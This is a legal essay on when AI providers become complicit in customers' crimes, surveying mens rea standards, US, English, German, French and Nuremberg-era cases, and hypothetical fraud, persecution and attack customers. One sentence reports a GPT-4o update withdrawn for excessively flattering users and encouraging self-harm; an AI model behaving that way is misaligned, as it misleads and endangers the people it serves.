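# Knowledge or purpose: when an AI provider is responsible for its customers' wrongdoing

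## The parts of complicity and the kinds of AI provider

Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. A person becomes complicit by helping or encouraging the wrongdoer. Versions of the idea exist in criminal law, in civil suits for damages and in the rules on states that aid other states. Lawyers call the wrongdoer the principal and the helper the accessory. For more than a century they have disagreed about whether the accessory must want the wrong to happen or need only know that the help will serve it. The same question now arises for AI providers, the companies that make AI models available to others. One model can serve millions of customers, and a few of them will use it to defraud, persecute or kill.

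In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), Lord Hughes and Lord Toulson stated the basic criminal rule that an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal. A man who keeps watch outside a bank is as guilty of the robbery as the man who goes in with a shotgun, and so is someone who paid for the raid but was never there.

Complicity is different from committing a wrong oneself. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers to criminal liability for generative AI, distinguishes the primary liability of those who commit the act from the secondary liability of those who assist it, encourage it or conspire in it. Indiana prosecutors brought a primary charge of reckless homicide against the Ford Motor Company after a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, but the jury acquitted the company. That charge required no other wrongdoer, because the whole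 case was about what Ford's executives knew about the tank and what they did about it. Negligence claims likewise depend on the defendant's own carelessness. Strict liability requires proof only of the forbidden conduct, not of any state of mind. A company could face any of these kinds of liability over its AI model without being an accessory to anyone else's wrong.

Complicity requires a wrong by a principal, an act that helps it, and a particular state of mind (*mens rea*) in the helper. In criminal law the act is usually easy to establish. Sherif Girgis notes in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability* (2013) that handing over a weapon or giving a word of advice counts. The prosecutor must show only that the help could have contributed to the crime, not that the crime would have failed without it. English law is similar, though the UK Supreme Court added that help can be too distant from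 the crime in time, place or circumstances to count. Some other bodies of law require substantial assistance, meaning help that makes a real difference to the wrong.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a set of model provisions that the American Law Institute drafted for US states, a failure to act can lead to liability only where the law makes it sufficient or imposes a duty to act. This limit matters less for AI providers because a company that keeps answering a customer's requests is acting, and supplying the service can itself be the act of help. The provider may supply a generic service, offered on the same terms to everyone and mostly put to lawful use, or tailored assistance, which it designs or adjusts for one customer or one unlawful use.

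With the bar for the act so low, most of the sorting of guilty helpers from innocent ones falls to the state of mind.

### The scale of mental states

Girgis imagines a cashier who sells a hammer to a man planning a break-in, and who makes the sale only to please a supervisor. The same sale can illustrate every mental state from purpose down to negligence. The definitions below follow the *Model Penal Code*, except for wilful blindness, a term the Code does not use.

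| State of mind | What it means | The cashier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The helper's conscious object is that the wrong happen or become easier | Sells the hammer so that the break-in will succeed |
| Knowledge | The helper is aware of the relevant facts, and practically certain of the relevant results | Has heard the plan from the buyer, and wants only to make the sale |
| Wilful blindness | The helper strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it | Cuts the buyer off when he starts to explain |
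| Recklessness | The helper is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it | Thinks a break-in quite possible and sells anyway |
| Negligence | The helper is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | Misses hints that any attentive cashier would have caught |

The first four depend on the helper's actual state of mind, while negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. Under the Code, recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from ordinary standards, so a small lapse is not enough.

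Purpose is different from motive. Justice Samuel Alito illustrated the difference in a partial dissent in *Rosemond v. United States*, a case on armed drug dealing, with the example of a man who steals bread to feed his family but still intends to steal. By the same reasoning, a hired lookout who cares only about his fee may well have the purpose that the robbery succeed, since he is there to help it succeed. The cashier is also in it for the money, but nothing she is trying to do depends on the break-in. Evidence that a company only wanted revenue therefore does not settle whether it acted with purpose.

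The line between knowledge and wilful blindness is also unclear. The Code treats a person as knowing a fact if she is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless she actually believes that it does not. It does not require her to have deliberately avoided finding out. Many courts treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge, under varying conditions.

The same words also mean different things in different texts. In the Code, "intentionally" is a synonym for "purposely". Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines intent more widely. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The second alternative is close to what the Code calls knowledge. English law has a third usage. An accessory must intend to assist the crime, but the UK Supreme Court accepted that someone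 can intend this without any positive wish that the particular offence take place, and suggested an arms supplier as a possible case. Saying that a legal system "requires intent" therefore doesn't establish whether it requires purpose or only knowledge.

### What the helper must know about

A helper's state of mind, such as knowledge, can concern several different things. H2O's *Mens Rea*, a chapter in an online criminal law casebook, has students ask of every case, "mens rea with regard to what?" Girgis separates the helper's attitude toward his own conduct, toward the principal's act, and toward the circumstances or results of that act.

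The helper must have acted deliberately, which is rarely hard to show. A company that sells access to a model does so deliberately, even if no employee chose to answer a given request.

The long-running dispute is over what an accomplice must know or intend about the principal's act. A seller may know she is handing over a hammer without knowing that the buyer has a plan for it. If she does know of the plan, the dispute is over whether that knowledge is enough to make her complicit or whether she must also share the buyer's aim.

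The next part of complicity is how precisely the helper must foresee the particular wrong. An accessory must know the facts that make the conduct a crime, but need not know the method. Two precedents that the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Jogee* illustrate this. In *Maxwell*, a member of the Ulster Volunteer Force, a terrorist organisation, guided a car of men to a country inn. He knew they meant to attack it, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. That knowledge was enough to make him an accessory, because the bombing fell within the range of crimes he intentionally assisted. In *Johnson v Youden*, a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum and took the extra money in advance. The court quashed the convictions of two of his solicitors, who handled the sale without knowing about the extra payment that made it criminal.

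Responsibility can also depend on when someone learns of the crime. In the US Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the defendant had joined a marijuana sale at which somebody in his group fired a gun, and prosecutors charged him with aiding an armed drug crime. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that his intent had to cover the whole crime, including the gun. Someone who actively takes part while knowing that a companion will be armed has that intent, even if he dislikes the idea. But he must know early enough to do something about it, such as walk away, and learning of the gun when it is fired is too late. The majority limited this rule to active participants, and in a footnote it declined to decide the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how he will use the weapon. Most AI providers look more like the shop owner than like an active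 participant.

A business with a very large number of customers can be practically certain that its service is helping some of them do wrong, without knowing which ones. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and each independently has a one in ten thousand chance of belonging to a fraudster. The expected number of fraudulent accounts is 100, and the chance that there are none is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000, or about e^−100, which is effectively zero. Yet the odds are 9,999 to 1 that the holder of any given account is not a fraudster. The provider has general knowledge, which means being aware that some unidentified customers misuse the service. Specific knowledge means being aware that an identified customer is using it for an identifiable wrong. People ordinarily call both "knowledge", but a rule that treated them alike would make nearly every large business that serves the public an accessory.

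### What different providers can see and control

How a company supplies a model largely determines what it can find out about the model's use. Just Security's guide divides the companies behind generative AI into creators, operators and integrators. A creator makes a model, choosing the training data and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). An operator is a creator that also offers its model to users through its own interface, so it keeps some control over the model and can monitor the exchanges. An integrator builds another company's model into its own service, as a bank does with a customer-service chatbot. In the guide's analysis, secondary liability is mainly a concern for operators and integrators, because they may be able to see what users are doing.

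That is a sensible starting point, but it is too coarse for questions about knowledge. Two operators can see very different amounts.

A company that runs its own chatbot is an operator in the fullest sense. Conversations pass through its servers, and it can close accounts and change the model for all users at once. OpenAI did that in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of what a company can do while it still holds the only copy of the model.

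When a provider sells programmatic access through an API, the customer's software sits between the provider and the people who type the requests, and the provider may never learn who they are. How much of the traffic it can read depends on its own settings. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. Approved customers can opt for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs, but they must then make sure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still retains images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement for certain models and customers to investigate severe risks.

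Zero retention makes some misuse harder to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers checked each interaction separately. OpenAI announced a system, Private Safety Processing, to look for patterns across requests without keeping the content. Its competitor Anthropic had instead introduced 30-day retention for business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic soon announced plans to soften the rule. Because an API seller's ignorance is partly something it has chosen or sold, wilful blindness will matter a great deal for this group.

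An integrator can be better placed than the model's creator to notice and stop misuse. A bank that runs a chatbot on another company's model, for example, knows its account holders by name and can read what they ask, even where the creator keeps no record of the conversations. The bank cannot retrain the model unless the creator lets it, but it can filter requests and block users.

A supplier that installs a system on the customer's own servers does not fit the guide's scheme well, because it may know what the system is for without seeing how it is used. Before delivery, it may learn more about the customer's purpose than a chatbot company does, through the tender, the specification and months of meetings. After delivery, it may see nothing of the system's use unless the contract has its engineers return for maintenance.

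A publisher of downloadable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the least control over how its model is used. Anyone can copy the files and run them on private machines. Casper and colleagues note that no one can centrally monitor or moderate such models, that users can easily switch off any external filter that ships with them, and that thousands of versions already exist with their safeguards trained away. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, so the worry is about highly motivated users. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that after release the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. If a court applied *Rosemond*'s rule on timing to a publisher, only what the publisher knew by the time of release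 could count. An API seller provides help anew with each request, so what it learns after one request can bear on the help it gives later.

### Three customers

Three invented customers show how these differences combine.

The first is a fraud ring. Its members open a self-service account with an API seller, pay by card, accept the terms of use and never speak to an employee. They use the model to write messages that impersonate well-known banks and to keep up conversations with people who reply. Most of these requests, viewed individually, look like those of an ordinary customer-service firm. The provider knows that some of its customers commit fraud, but whether it knows about this ring depends on what its classifiers flag, which records it keeps and who reviews them.

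The second is a police ministry that wants a system to find members of a religion its government has banned, by combining camera images, phone records and lists of people who attended certain funerals. No standard product does this, so the provider's engineers adapt a model to the ministry's specification and install it on the ministry's servers. They know who the customer is and how it will use the system before they start, but they may not want anyone to be arrested. The ban is valid under domestic law, so any wrong must be found in another body of law.

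The third customer is a man who uses a chatbot on his phone. Over several evenings he asks how various weapons work, which are easiest to get, and when a certain public building is busiest. A novelist or a security guard might ask the same things. The chatbot answers some of the questions and declines others. The company stores the conversations on its servers, but no employee has read them when he attacks the building a week later.

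## Domestic criminal law: suppliers who know what their customers are doing

The U.S. federal statute on accessories covers anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces, or procures" a crime. It doesn't specify a state of mind, so judges have had to infer one from the verbs, and since the 1930s they have disagreed about what the verbs require. Many of the leading cases concern people who sold ordinary things to criminals, and a company selling access to a model resembles those sellers more than it resembles a lookout or a getaway driver.

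### Counterfeit notes, silverware, sugar and morphine

In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and the police caught Dorsey trying to pass them in Brooklyn. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed the conviction. He accepted that Peoni might be liable in a civil suit for so natural a consequence of his sale. But to be an accessory to a crime, Hand thought, a person must "seek by his action to make it succeed", and Peoni did not care what Regno did with the notes. The opinion became the classic statement of the purpose standard, though its facts are a weak test of it. Nothing suggested that Peoni knew of Dorsey, so a court that required only specific knowledge would probably have reversed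 his conviction too.

Hand extended the idea to merchants early in 1940. Prosecutors had charged 68 people over 22 illegal stills near Utica, New York, and a jury had convicted five dealers in sugar, yeast and tin cans along with the distillers. Hand's court reversed the dealers' convictions. It assumed that all five knew where their goods ended up, but held that a seller does not become a criminal merely by continuing a normally lawful trade. To be guilty, he must make the buyer's venture his own and have a stake in it.

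In June 1940 the Fourth Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Backun v. United States*. Backun kept stolen silverware in a closet and a cellar in New York, where nobody would buy it second-hand. He sold it cheaply, and partly on credit, to Zucker, who was about to take it to pawnbrokers in the South. Prosecutors charged both men with transporting stolen goods across state lines. Judge John Parker reasoned that somebody who gave a felon the means for a crime, knowing what they were for, would be guilty, and he saw no reason to treat a seller more leniently. He thought a man who sold a gun to someone he knew was planning a murder would be guilty even if he charged full price. Because the seller could have refused, Parker argued, he assents to the crime by selling. Parker limited the argument to felonies, which he thought every citizen had a moral duty to prevent.

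If assent means only knowledge plus the freedom to refuse, almost every knowing supplier assents. But Parker did not need to go that far. He considered Backun more than a mere seller, since Backun had picked Zucker as a buyer because Zucker would carry the silver away, and he relied on that evidence of purpose as a separate ground. The court still reversed the conviction because witnesses valued the pieces they could identify as stolen at well under the statutory minimum of $5,000, so Parker's statement of the knowledge standard, the best-known American one, did not affect the result.

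The Supreme Court ruled on the Utica case in December 1940, in *United States v. Falcone*, but avoided the question. Justice Harlan Stone ruled for the dealers on a narrow ground. Prosecutors had charged a conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing that it exists. The evidence that the dealers knew of one was thin. One sugar dealer had called at a restaurant popular with the distillers to collect for a monument to Marconi. A grocer had refused a distiller credit because his business was "too risky". The refusal might show that the grocer knew about a still, but not that he knew of a conspiracy. Prosecutors had not charged the dealers with aiding the distilling itself, so the Court did not say whether they would have been guilty of that.

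Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conviction in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A mail-order wholesaler had sold morphine to a doctor in a small South Carolina town who was supplying addicts. The company promoted bulk sales despite repeated warnings and sold him more than 300 times what his practice normally needed. Unlike sugar, morphine was legally restricted, which made it more likely that the seller knew of the illegal use and made a long run of eager selling better evidence that the seller meant to promote that use. The Court still treated knowledge and intent as separate, but a jury could infer intent from knowledge where it found "informed and interested cooperation".

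The American Law Institute had to choose between Hand's view and Parker's when it drafted the *Model Penal Code* in the 1950s. An early draft would have made an accomplice of anyone who knew of another's criminal purpose and knowingly gave substantial help. The commentary's examples include a landlord who lets rooms for a brothel, a telephone company that serves a bookmaker, and a farm boy who clears the ground for a still. The Institute rejected the draft, and section 2.06 now requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. When the crime requires causing a result such as death, however, an accomplice in the conduct needs only the state of mind toward that result that the crime itself requires. Someone who urges a friend to race through a village can therefore be an accomplice to manslaughter without wanting anyone to die.

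### The answering service

In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal explained in more detail how a court might infer purpose from knowledge. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service, and some of his subscribers were prostitutes. He told the police that he had only nine or ten such subscribers while a competitor had 60 or 70, that he kept separate records on them, and that he tolerated them as long as they paid. He knew that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute because he had been her client, and he knew she paid for 500 calls a month. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution.

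Justice Macklin Fleming held that a supplier joins a conspiracy only if he knows of the illegal use and intends to further it. Lauria's admissions proved that he knew, and his knowledge was specific at least about Terry. Prosecutors could prove intent directly, as they could in a companion case the court decided the same day.

In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Roy* (1967), a policewoman posing as a prostitute signed up with another answering service. Its operator, Theresa Roy, advised her to check her clients' references and not to get greedy. The court would not have treated that advice as enough by itself, but Roy then put the policewoman through to a prostitute with customers to spare, and the two discussed a 60–40 split. Fleming wrote that answering telephones was a lawful business even for someone who knew what the calls were about, but that matching prostitutes with surplus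 clients was a separate and wholly unlawful business. Roy may have made no extra money from the match, but that did not excuse her.

Without direct evidence of intent, a court may still infer it from knowledge if the supplier has acquired a special interest in the crime. One sign is an inflated price, as when a landlord charges a prostitute far above the going rate for a room. Another is a product with no honest use, such as marked cards sold to casinos or a racing wire that only bookmakers needed. A court might also infer intent from volume, if one buyer takes far more than any lawful need would explain or if criminals make up a large share of the seller's trade. Lauria charged his usual rates for an ordinary service, and prosecutors offered no evidence of unusual volume.

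The seriousness of the crime also mattered. Fleming thought that an operator who kept serving callers he knew were using his lines to collect ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money might be guilty on knowledge alone. He said the same of a petrol seller who knew that the buyer was making firebombs for terrorism. Knowledge alone was never enough for misdemeanours, the less serious class of crime, which included prostitution. Fleming declined to say whether it would be enough for every felony, and he had particular doubts about acts that are crimes only because a statute prohibits them.

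The reasoning about grave crimes is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. A high price or a product with no honest use is evidence of the seller's aims, but the gravity of the buyer's crime is not. A petrol seller can be as indifferent to a buyer's crime as Lauria was to his customers'. In effect, the court proposed that knowledge should be enough for liability in the worst crimes, but described this as a way of proving purpose. It did not need the proposal to decide the case, because it upheld the dismissal of the charges. Fleming added that the authorities could license answering services, or the legislature could make it a crime to knowingly serve prostitutes.

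In *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, Sheppard (2026) applied the case to OpenAI. Before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the gunman had asked ChatGPT about ammunition and about the busiest time at the student union. Florida's attorney general later opened a criminal investigation. Sheppard, a defence specialist who teaches criminal law in California, expected any developers charged to have a defence like Lauria's, because they had no stake in the killings and no desire to help. But she did not discuss what the court had said about serious crimes, and Fleming's petrol seller had no stake in the attack either. If no employee knew of the plan, that lack of knowledge is a stronger defence for the developers than their indifference to whether the crime happened.

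### Whether *Rosemond* settled anything

In *Rosemond* (2014), which concerned a gun fired at a marijuana sale, the Supreme Court had a chance to resolve the federal dispute. All the justices agreed that an active participant who knows about the gun in advance can be guilty of aiding the gun crime without wanting anyone to use the gun. Justice Kagan wrote that it makes no difference whether he joins in "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

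According to SCOTUSblog's commentary on the decision, the passage about the happy heart comes close to adopting a knowledge test, but two footnotes confuse the matter. One leaves the gun-shop owner's case open, and the other endorses Hand's formula from *Peoni*, in which the accessory wishes to bring the crime about. Justice Alito complained in his partial dissent that the majority used the language of knowledge and purpose interchangeably, though he thought the difference between the two tests slight.

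The passages can be reconciled. Anyone who takes an active part in a drug sale has the purpose of making it succeed. The gun is a fact about the sale, and they only need to know about it. On this reading, *Rosemond* requires purpose toward the criminal venture but only knowledge of its details, so a supplier who knows everything but is not trying to make the venture succeed is not guilty of aiding and abetting. The Court's civil decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) supports this reading. But because of the footnote, a prosecutor can still argue that a shopkeeper who knows about the crime is guilty, and a court might agree if the crime is serious enough.

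### A smaller crime for the knowing helper

New York has a separate offence for people like the shopkeeper, called criminal facilitation (Penal Law, article 115). It requires less than the ordinary accomplice rule, under which a helper must intentionally aid the crime and have the state of mind the crime requires. A person commits facilitation if he believes he is probably aiding someone who intends a crime, gives that person the means or opportunity to commit it, and does in fact help him commit a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour that carries less than a year in jail. If the principal intends and commits a felony of the gravest class, such as murder, the helper's offence is also a felony, though a much less serious one than the principal's.

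Under the ordinary rule, a court must either convict a knowing supplier of the buyer's own crime or acquit him. A facilitation offense lets the court convict him of a crime that better describes what he did, but it requires only "believing it probable", which is less than knowledge. A provider that thinks an account more likely than not belongs to a fraudster would therefore risk liability with each answer it supplied, if that help then contributed to a felony. The belief must concern a person the provider is actually aiding, so being statistically certain that some customers are criminals is not enough.

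Arizona and Kentucky have facilitation offences that require knowledge instead of purpose. In 1971 a national commission proposed one for the federal code, but Congress never enacted it. The offence would have been limited to people who knowingly give substantial assistance to a felony, and courts would have had to consider whether the criminal could readily and lawfully have got the same goods or services elsewhere. That factor would have favoured sellers of sugar, and it would favour a company whose model does no more than a dozen competing ones.

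### England, Germany and France

English courts have been more willing to convict sellers who are indifferent to their customers' crimes. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge clerk at a colliery told a lorry driver that he was carrying nearly four tons too much coal. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket that completed the sale. The Divisional Court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the driving of an overloaded lorry. Mr Justice Devlin gave the same example as Parker had in *Backun*, saying that a man who sells a gun for a murder may care only about the money and still be an abettor. One judge dissented because he saw no intention to encourage the offence. The clerk's position resembles an API seller's, since he was handling one routine transaction among many and learned of the offence while he could still refuse.

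The rule has exceptions that are hard to derive from it. In *Gillick* (1985) the House of Lords held that a doctor who in good faith prescribes contraceptives to a girl under 16 does not abet unlawful sex, even if he is sure it will take place. In *Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court narrowed accessory liability more generally. It abolished a rule, about 30 years old, that someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of a further crime he merely foresaw his companion might commit, and it held that foresight is only evidence of intent. It did not overrule *Gamble*, so a supplier who is certain of the buyer's crime still risks conviction, but one who thinks the crime only possible has a much better defence.

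English prosecutors can also use section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which punishes a person who does something capable of assisting an offence, believing that someone will commit the offence and that the act will assist it. The person is liable even if the offence is never committed. Acting reasonably is a defence, and in assessing it a court considers the seriousness of the expected offence and the purpose for which the defendant claims to have acted.

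German law sets a lower mental threshold, so it needs some way to protect ordinary trade. Section 27 of the Criminal Code punishes intentional help with another person's intentional crime, but German lawyers treat a result as intended if someone regards it as possible and accepts it (*dolus eventualis*). Taken literally, that could cover a shopkeeper who sells a screwdriver to a customer he suspects will use it for a burglary. Scholars have long argued about such "neutral" acts, meaning help that would have been given to anyone. Some would exempt all conduct that follows the normal rules of a trade, while others would give trade no special treatment.

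The Federal Court of Justice took a middle position in a 2000 decision about bank staff who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. A helper is guilty if he knows that the principal's conduct aims solely at a crime, because his help then loses its everyday character. If he only thinks a criminal use is possible, he is normally innocent, unless he saw so high a risk that he was in effect supporting someone plainly inclined to crime. The test depends on the customer's conduct as well as the helper's knowledge, so a bank or an AI provider has a stronger defence if its customer is a mostly lawful business with one criminal department than if the customer's whole business is criminal.

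Knowledge of that kind is hard to prove against a large host. The operators of the "CyberBunker", a data centre in a former military bunker in western Germany, rented servers to drug markets on the dark web. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of taking part in a criminal organisation, but not of aiding the roughly 249,000 crimes that customers had committed through the servers, because prosecutors had not shown that the defendants knew enough about those particular crimes. German criminal law also punishes only individuals, so a prosecutor would have to find a manager or engineer who knew about the customers' crimes. The company itself faces at most an administrative fine.

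French law comes closest to requiring only knowledge. Article 121-7 of the Penal Code makes an accomplice of anyone who knowingly (*sciemment*) facilitates the preparation or commission of a crime by aid or assistance. In 2021, in proceedings against the cement company Lafarge over payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest criminal court confirmed that a business motive does not rule out complicity. In August 2024, investigating judges in Paris placed Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, under formal investigation (which is not a finding of guilt) for complicity in its users' crimes, including drug trafficking and the distribution of child sexual abuse images.

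### Backpage and FedEx

Two American prosecutions of companies with criminal customers ended very differently. One involved Backpage.com, a classified advertising site that the US Justice Department seized in 2018. The department charged seven people under the Travel Act, which requires an intent to promote or facilitate an unlawful activity. According to the indictment, staff cut explicit language from prostitution advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderation, and capped the number of reports sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified. In 2023 a jury convicted two other executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of conspiring to facilitate prostitution. It convicted the co-founder Michael Lacey only of money laundering, and acquitted two operations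 managers who had supervised moderation.

FedEx carried parcels for online pharmacies that sold controlled drugs to anyone who filled out a questionnaire. The 2014 indictment alleged that drug regulators and members of Congress had repeatedly warned the company, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their operators had been arrested. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial in 2016 before Judge Charles Breyer, who had doubted before the trial that prosecutors could prove knowledge and intent. He asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop serving any online pharmacy. Four days into the trial, the government dropped the case without explanation.

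Just Security's guide draws three factors from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx. The first is how detailed the help was. Backpage's staff rewrote individual advertisements, while FedEx delivered packages. The second is who benefited. Backpage's advice on disguising prostitution advertisements helped only people selling prostitution, while FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers. The third is business strategy. Backpage pursued the prostitution market after its competitor Craigslist had left it, while the pharmacies were a small fraction of FedEx's business.

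These factors largely restate *Lauria* and *Roy* for larger companies, which is a point in their favour, but they are weak as precedent. The FedEx case ended without a verdict, and the government's reasons for withdrawing are unknown, so any explanation based on business strategy is a guess. Prosecutors charged the Backpage defendants with primary crimes that have an intent requirement similar to an accomplice's. The factors are more useful as a list of what prosecutors would look for in an AI company's files. Every factor would count against a provider that trained a model to write convincing bank impersonations and advertised it where fraudsters gather. A company that sold everyone the same model and answered abuse reports slowly would look much more like FedEx.

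The Justice Department took a similar position in August 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, spoke to a cryptocurrency audience. He said that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse, and that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He also called the law technology neutral, which is why Just Security reads the speech as a guide to AI cases. But a speech does not bind courts, or the state prosecutors who enforce most American criminal law. Galeotti also left open what counts as criminal intent when a developer knows exactly what a customer is doing.

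The cryptocurrency cases from around the time of the speech show how much depends on the charge. Two weeks before it, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, a service for obscuring the origin of digital money, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. In November 2025, after the speech, judges sentenced the two founders of a similar service, Samourai Wallet, to five and four years in prison. Both had pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a business that transmitted money they knew to be criminal proceeds, and prosecutors had evidence that they had courted criminal users. Prosecutors had brought both cases before Galeotti spoke, so they are weak evidence of what new cases his department would bring. But they show that a knowledge offence written for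 one industry can reach suppliers whom the general law of complicity might miss, much as Fleming had suggested for answering services.

### The three customers

None of these legal systems would treat the API seller as an accessory until someone there connects the fraud ring's account with fraud, because until then the company has only general knowledge. Suppose an analyst reviews a flagged account, recognises the fake bank messages and reports the ring to a manager, who keeps the account open because it is profitable. Hand would still acquit, since the ring gets the ordinary service at the ordinary price. Parker would convict, because the fraud is a felony. A court following *Lauria* could go either way, though the remark about counterfeit money suggests that large-scale fraud might be serious enough. In New York the manager would risk a conviction for facilitation. English and French courts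 could convict by applying their rules straightforwardly, and a German court could convict the manager if he knew that the ring used the account only for fraud.

In the police ministry's case, state of mind is easier to prove than the underlying crime. A jury could infer purpose from the engineers' tailored work, even if the engineers would rather nobody went to prison. But an accessory is liable only if a principal commits a crime, and the arrests are lawful under the ministry's own law. Prosecutors in the provider's home country would usually have to show that their criminal law reaches what officials do abroad. Germany is unusual because section 9 of its Criminal Code applies German law to someone who helps from German soil with an act abroad, even if the act is not punishable where it takes place. Engineers who adapted the model in Munich could therefore face a charge of aiding unlawful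 imprisonment, although the court would first have to decide whether the arrests were unlawful under German law.

The case against a provider is weakest in the example of the man with the chatbot. No employee read his questions before the attack, so nobody at the company had the knowledge, let alone the purpose, that an accessory needs. Whether a company can know something that only its software has processed is a separate question. Even if a reviewer had read the conversations and left the account open, prosecutors would have to prove she believed that he planned to kill and was not, for example, researching a novel. If she thought an attack was only possible, she was at most reckless. Recklessness would not make her an accessory in England, France or the United States, and a German court would normally excuse such ordinary help.

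## International criminal law: helping with war crimes and crimes against humanity

The police ministry's arrests are lawful in its own country, so a prosecutor relying on ordinary criminal law may be unable to show that the ministry committed a crime for the provider to have helped with. The arrests may still be crimes under international criminal law, which covers war crimes and crimes against humanity. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture, imprisonment and persecution that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Persecution includes severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of their religion, and it is no defence that a domestic statute ordered it. Governments that commit these crimes on a large scale usually need suppliers, and courts have tried such suppliers since 1946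 without settling what makes them guilty.

### Poison gas and bank loans

The Hamburg firm Tesch & Stabenow sold Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide that the SS also used to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. In March 1946 a British military court tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge was that they had supplied the gas knowing that the SS would use it to kill interned Allied civilians. A former bookkeeper testified that he had read a travel report in which Tesch described a meeting with army leaders. According to the report, the leaders had complained about the burial of people they had shot, and Tesch had suggested gas and offered to train SS men to use it. The accused denied knowing that the SS would use the gas to kill people, and their lawyers argued that delousing a camp the size of Auschwitz required the amount of pesticide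 supplied.

The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members that they had to be sure of three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for. He did not tell them to decide whether the accused wanted the prisoners to die. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged both. It acquitted Drosihn, the technician. The judge advocate had advised that knowledge could not make Drosihn guilty if he could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries.

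*Tesch* is the clearest early example of the knowledge standard, but the court gave no reasons for its verdicts. If its members believed the bookkeeper, they also thought Tesch had done much more than sell pesticide. Weinbacher is closer to an ordinary supplier, since the case against him was mainly that he ran the firm while Tesch was travelling and must have known what Tesch knew.

Three years later, an American tribunal at Nuremberg reached a different result for Karl Rasche, a senior executive of the Dresdner Bank. The bank had lent large sums to SS enterprises that used slave labour. The tribunal found that experienced bankers do not make such loans without learning what the money is for, and that Rasche knew. It still acquitted him over the loans, reasoning that a bank sells credit as a merchant sells any other commodity, and does not become a partner in the borrower's business. Lending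 money or selling goods for an unlawful enterprise might be immoral, but the tribunal was not prepared to call it a violation of international law. It sentenced Rasche to seven years in prison for other offences, including plunder.

The two cases are hard to reconcile on the ground that gas kills people directly while money can pay for anything. The tribunal's reasoning about Rasche covered goods as well as loans, and another American tribunal had already convicted two men for giving money. The industrialist Friedrich Flick and his former associate Otto Steinbrinck had each contributed about 100,000 Reichsmarks a year to a fund for the SS leader Heinrich Himmler. The judges thought it did not matter whether the SS had spent the money on salaries or on lethal gas. Flick was a donor and Rasche a lender, so the fact that the loans were commercial seems to have mattered more than the fact that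 they were money. Learned Hand's reasoning about the sugar dealers would support treating a commercial lender differently from a donor, but John Parker's would not.

The tribunal that tried executives of the chemical company IG Farben in 1947–48 acquitted several who sat on the supervisory board of the company that controlled Zyklon B, because prosecutors had not proved that these executives knew about the killings. The tribunal also counted in the defendants' favour that Farben had stopped sending experimental drugs to SS doctors once it suspected them of criminal experiments. None of these courts bound the others, and American judges have since cited *Tesch* and the Rasche acquittal to support opposite standards.

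### Knowledge and specific direction

In 1993 the UN Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its statute made aiding and abetting punishable but did not define it. The judges therefore looked for a definition in customary international law, the rules that states follow consistently and regard as binding.

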